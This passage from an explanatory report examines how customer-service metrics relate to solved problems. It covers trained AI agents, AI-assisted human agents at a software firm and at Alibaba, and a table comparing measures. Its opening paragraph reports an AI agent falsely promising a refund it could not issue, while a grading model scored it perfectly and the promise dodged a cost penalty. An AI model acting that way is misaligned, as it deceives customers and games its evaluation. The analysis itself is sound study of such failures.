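In a more worrying example, a customer refuses to send a photograph of a bad meal and insists on a refund, which the agent cannot issue under its instructions. The agent answers, "I will initiate the refund process immediately". The language model that graded the conversation's logic gave it 12 out of 12, although the grading criteria prohibit promising refunds. The paper presents the conversation as an example of firm adherence to the rules. The false promise also avoided the cost penalty, which applies only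 to vouchers. The satisfaction score was only 2 out of 5, but a more trusting customer might have given a higher one.

There is also evidence that the training improved real task performance. On τ²-bench, the customer-service tasks that Kongsilp also used, the larger model's success rate rose after training from 44.7% to 47.4% on retail tasks, from 16% to 28% on airline tasks and from 17.5% to 24.6% on telecom tasks. The airline test has only 50 tasks, so its gain amounts to six more successes. Kongsilp's much smaller models had got worse when they learned from customers' reactions. The methods differ too much to say why the results differed, but Meituan's agent also received feedback on each turn, and it wasn't trained on tasks where the customer's thanks usually followed a failure.

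### Human agents with AI suggestions

Studies of human support agents have measured both ratings and resolutions. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 agents at a business software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with access to the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour.

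Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that most of this gain came from speed. Agents finished each chat sooner and handled more chats at once, while the share of chats they resolved rose only slightly. Net promoter score, a survey measure of whether customers would recommend the company, showed no clear change on average. Less skilled agents gained the most, resolving 30% more issues per hour. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Resolutions per hour is therefore a poor substitute for a resolution rate. An agent who goes from solving 8 of 10 problems in an hour to solving 9 of 15 resolves more per hour, but the share of customers who get help falls from 80% to 60%.

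In a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI in Action*) found that ratings and results can diverge. They studied 5,940 fairly new agents who handled about 2.56 million chats over four weeks. About half had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. To measure results, Alibaba recorded whether the customer came back with the same issue within three days, which happened after 38% of chats.

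Access to the assistant raised the average rating by 0.042 points, from 3.46 out of 5, and reduced the share of ratings of 1 or 2 by 1.2 percentage points, from 35%. It had almost no effect on repeat contacts. Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, so Ni and colleagues also estimated that using them every time would raise the rating by 0.184 points, still with no detectable change in repeat contacts. They suggest this is because the assistant helped agents respond faster and take more of the work off the customer, but Alibaba's rules still determined which refunds and exchanges agents could offer.

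The difference was largest among the fifth of agents with the lowest starting ratings. Their average rating rose by 0.81 points, again with no detectable change in repeat contacts. Some of this rise may be regression to the mean, because agents selected for a bad month usually do better in the next one, but that would not affect the result for all agents together. Among the fifth with the highest starting ratings, both measures worsened, with ratings falling by 0.28 points and repeat contacts rising by 0.9 percentage points.

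Nobody trained these agents on the ratings, but a company that did would have rewarded a change in service that left just as many customers coming back for help. The better ratings still reflect a benefit to customers, who waited less and had less to explain.

### Which measures observe a solved problem

Most of these measures infer that a problem was solved from something else.

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves open |
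|---|---|---|
| Fin's resolution count | The customer confirmed that the answer helped, or stopped replying | Whether the customer was right, or had given up |
| Fin's "outcome" | Fin completed the action it was set up to perform | Whether that action solved the problem |
| CX Score | An AI's judgment of the conversation | Whether promised actions happened and worked |
| OlaMind's resolution rate | The user marked the session resolved | Whether the user was right |
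| InteractCS-RL's "outcome" reward | A simulated customer's satisfaction | Everything that happens after the conversation |
| Alibaba's three-day measure | The customer did not return with the same issue | Whether the customer gave up or went elsewhere |
| A check of the account or database | The refund, booking or order is in the correct state | Whether this was what the customer needed |

Only the account check measures a result directly, and only when the customer asked for something that leaves a record. For a refund, the check covers nearly everything the customer wanted. But many support questions, such as how to connect a printer, change nothing in an account, so the business has to ask the customer a few days later whether the problem is solved.
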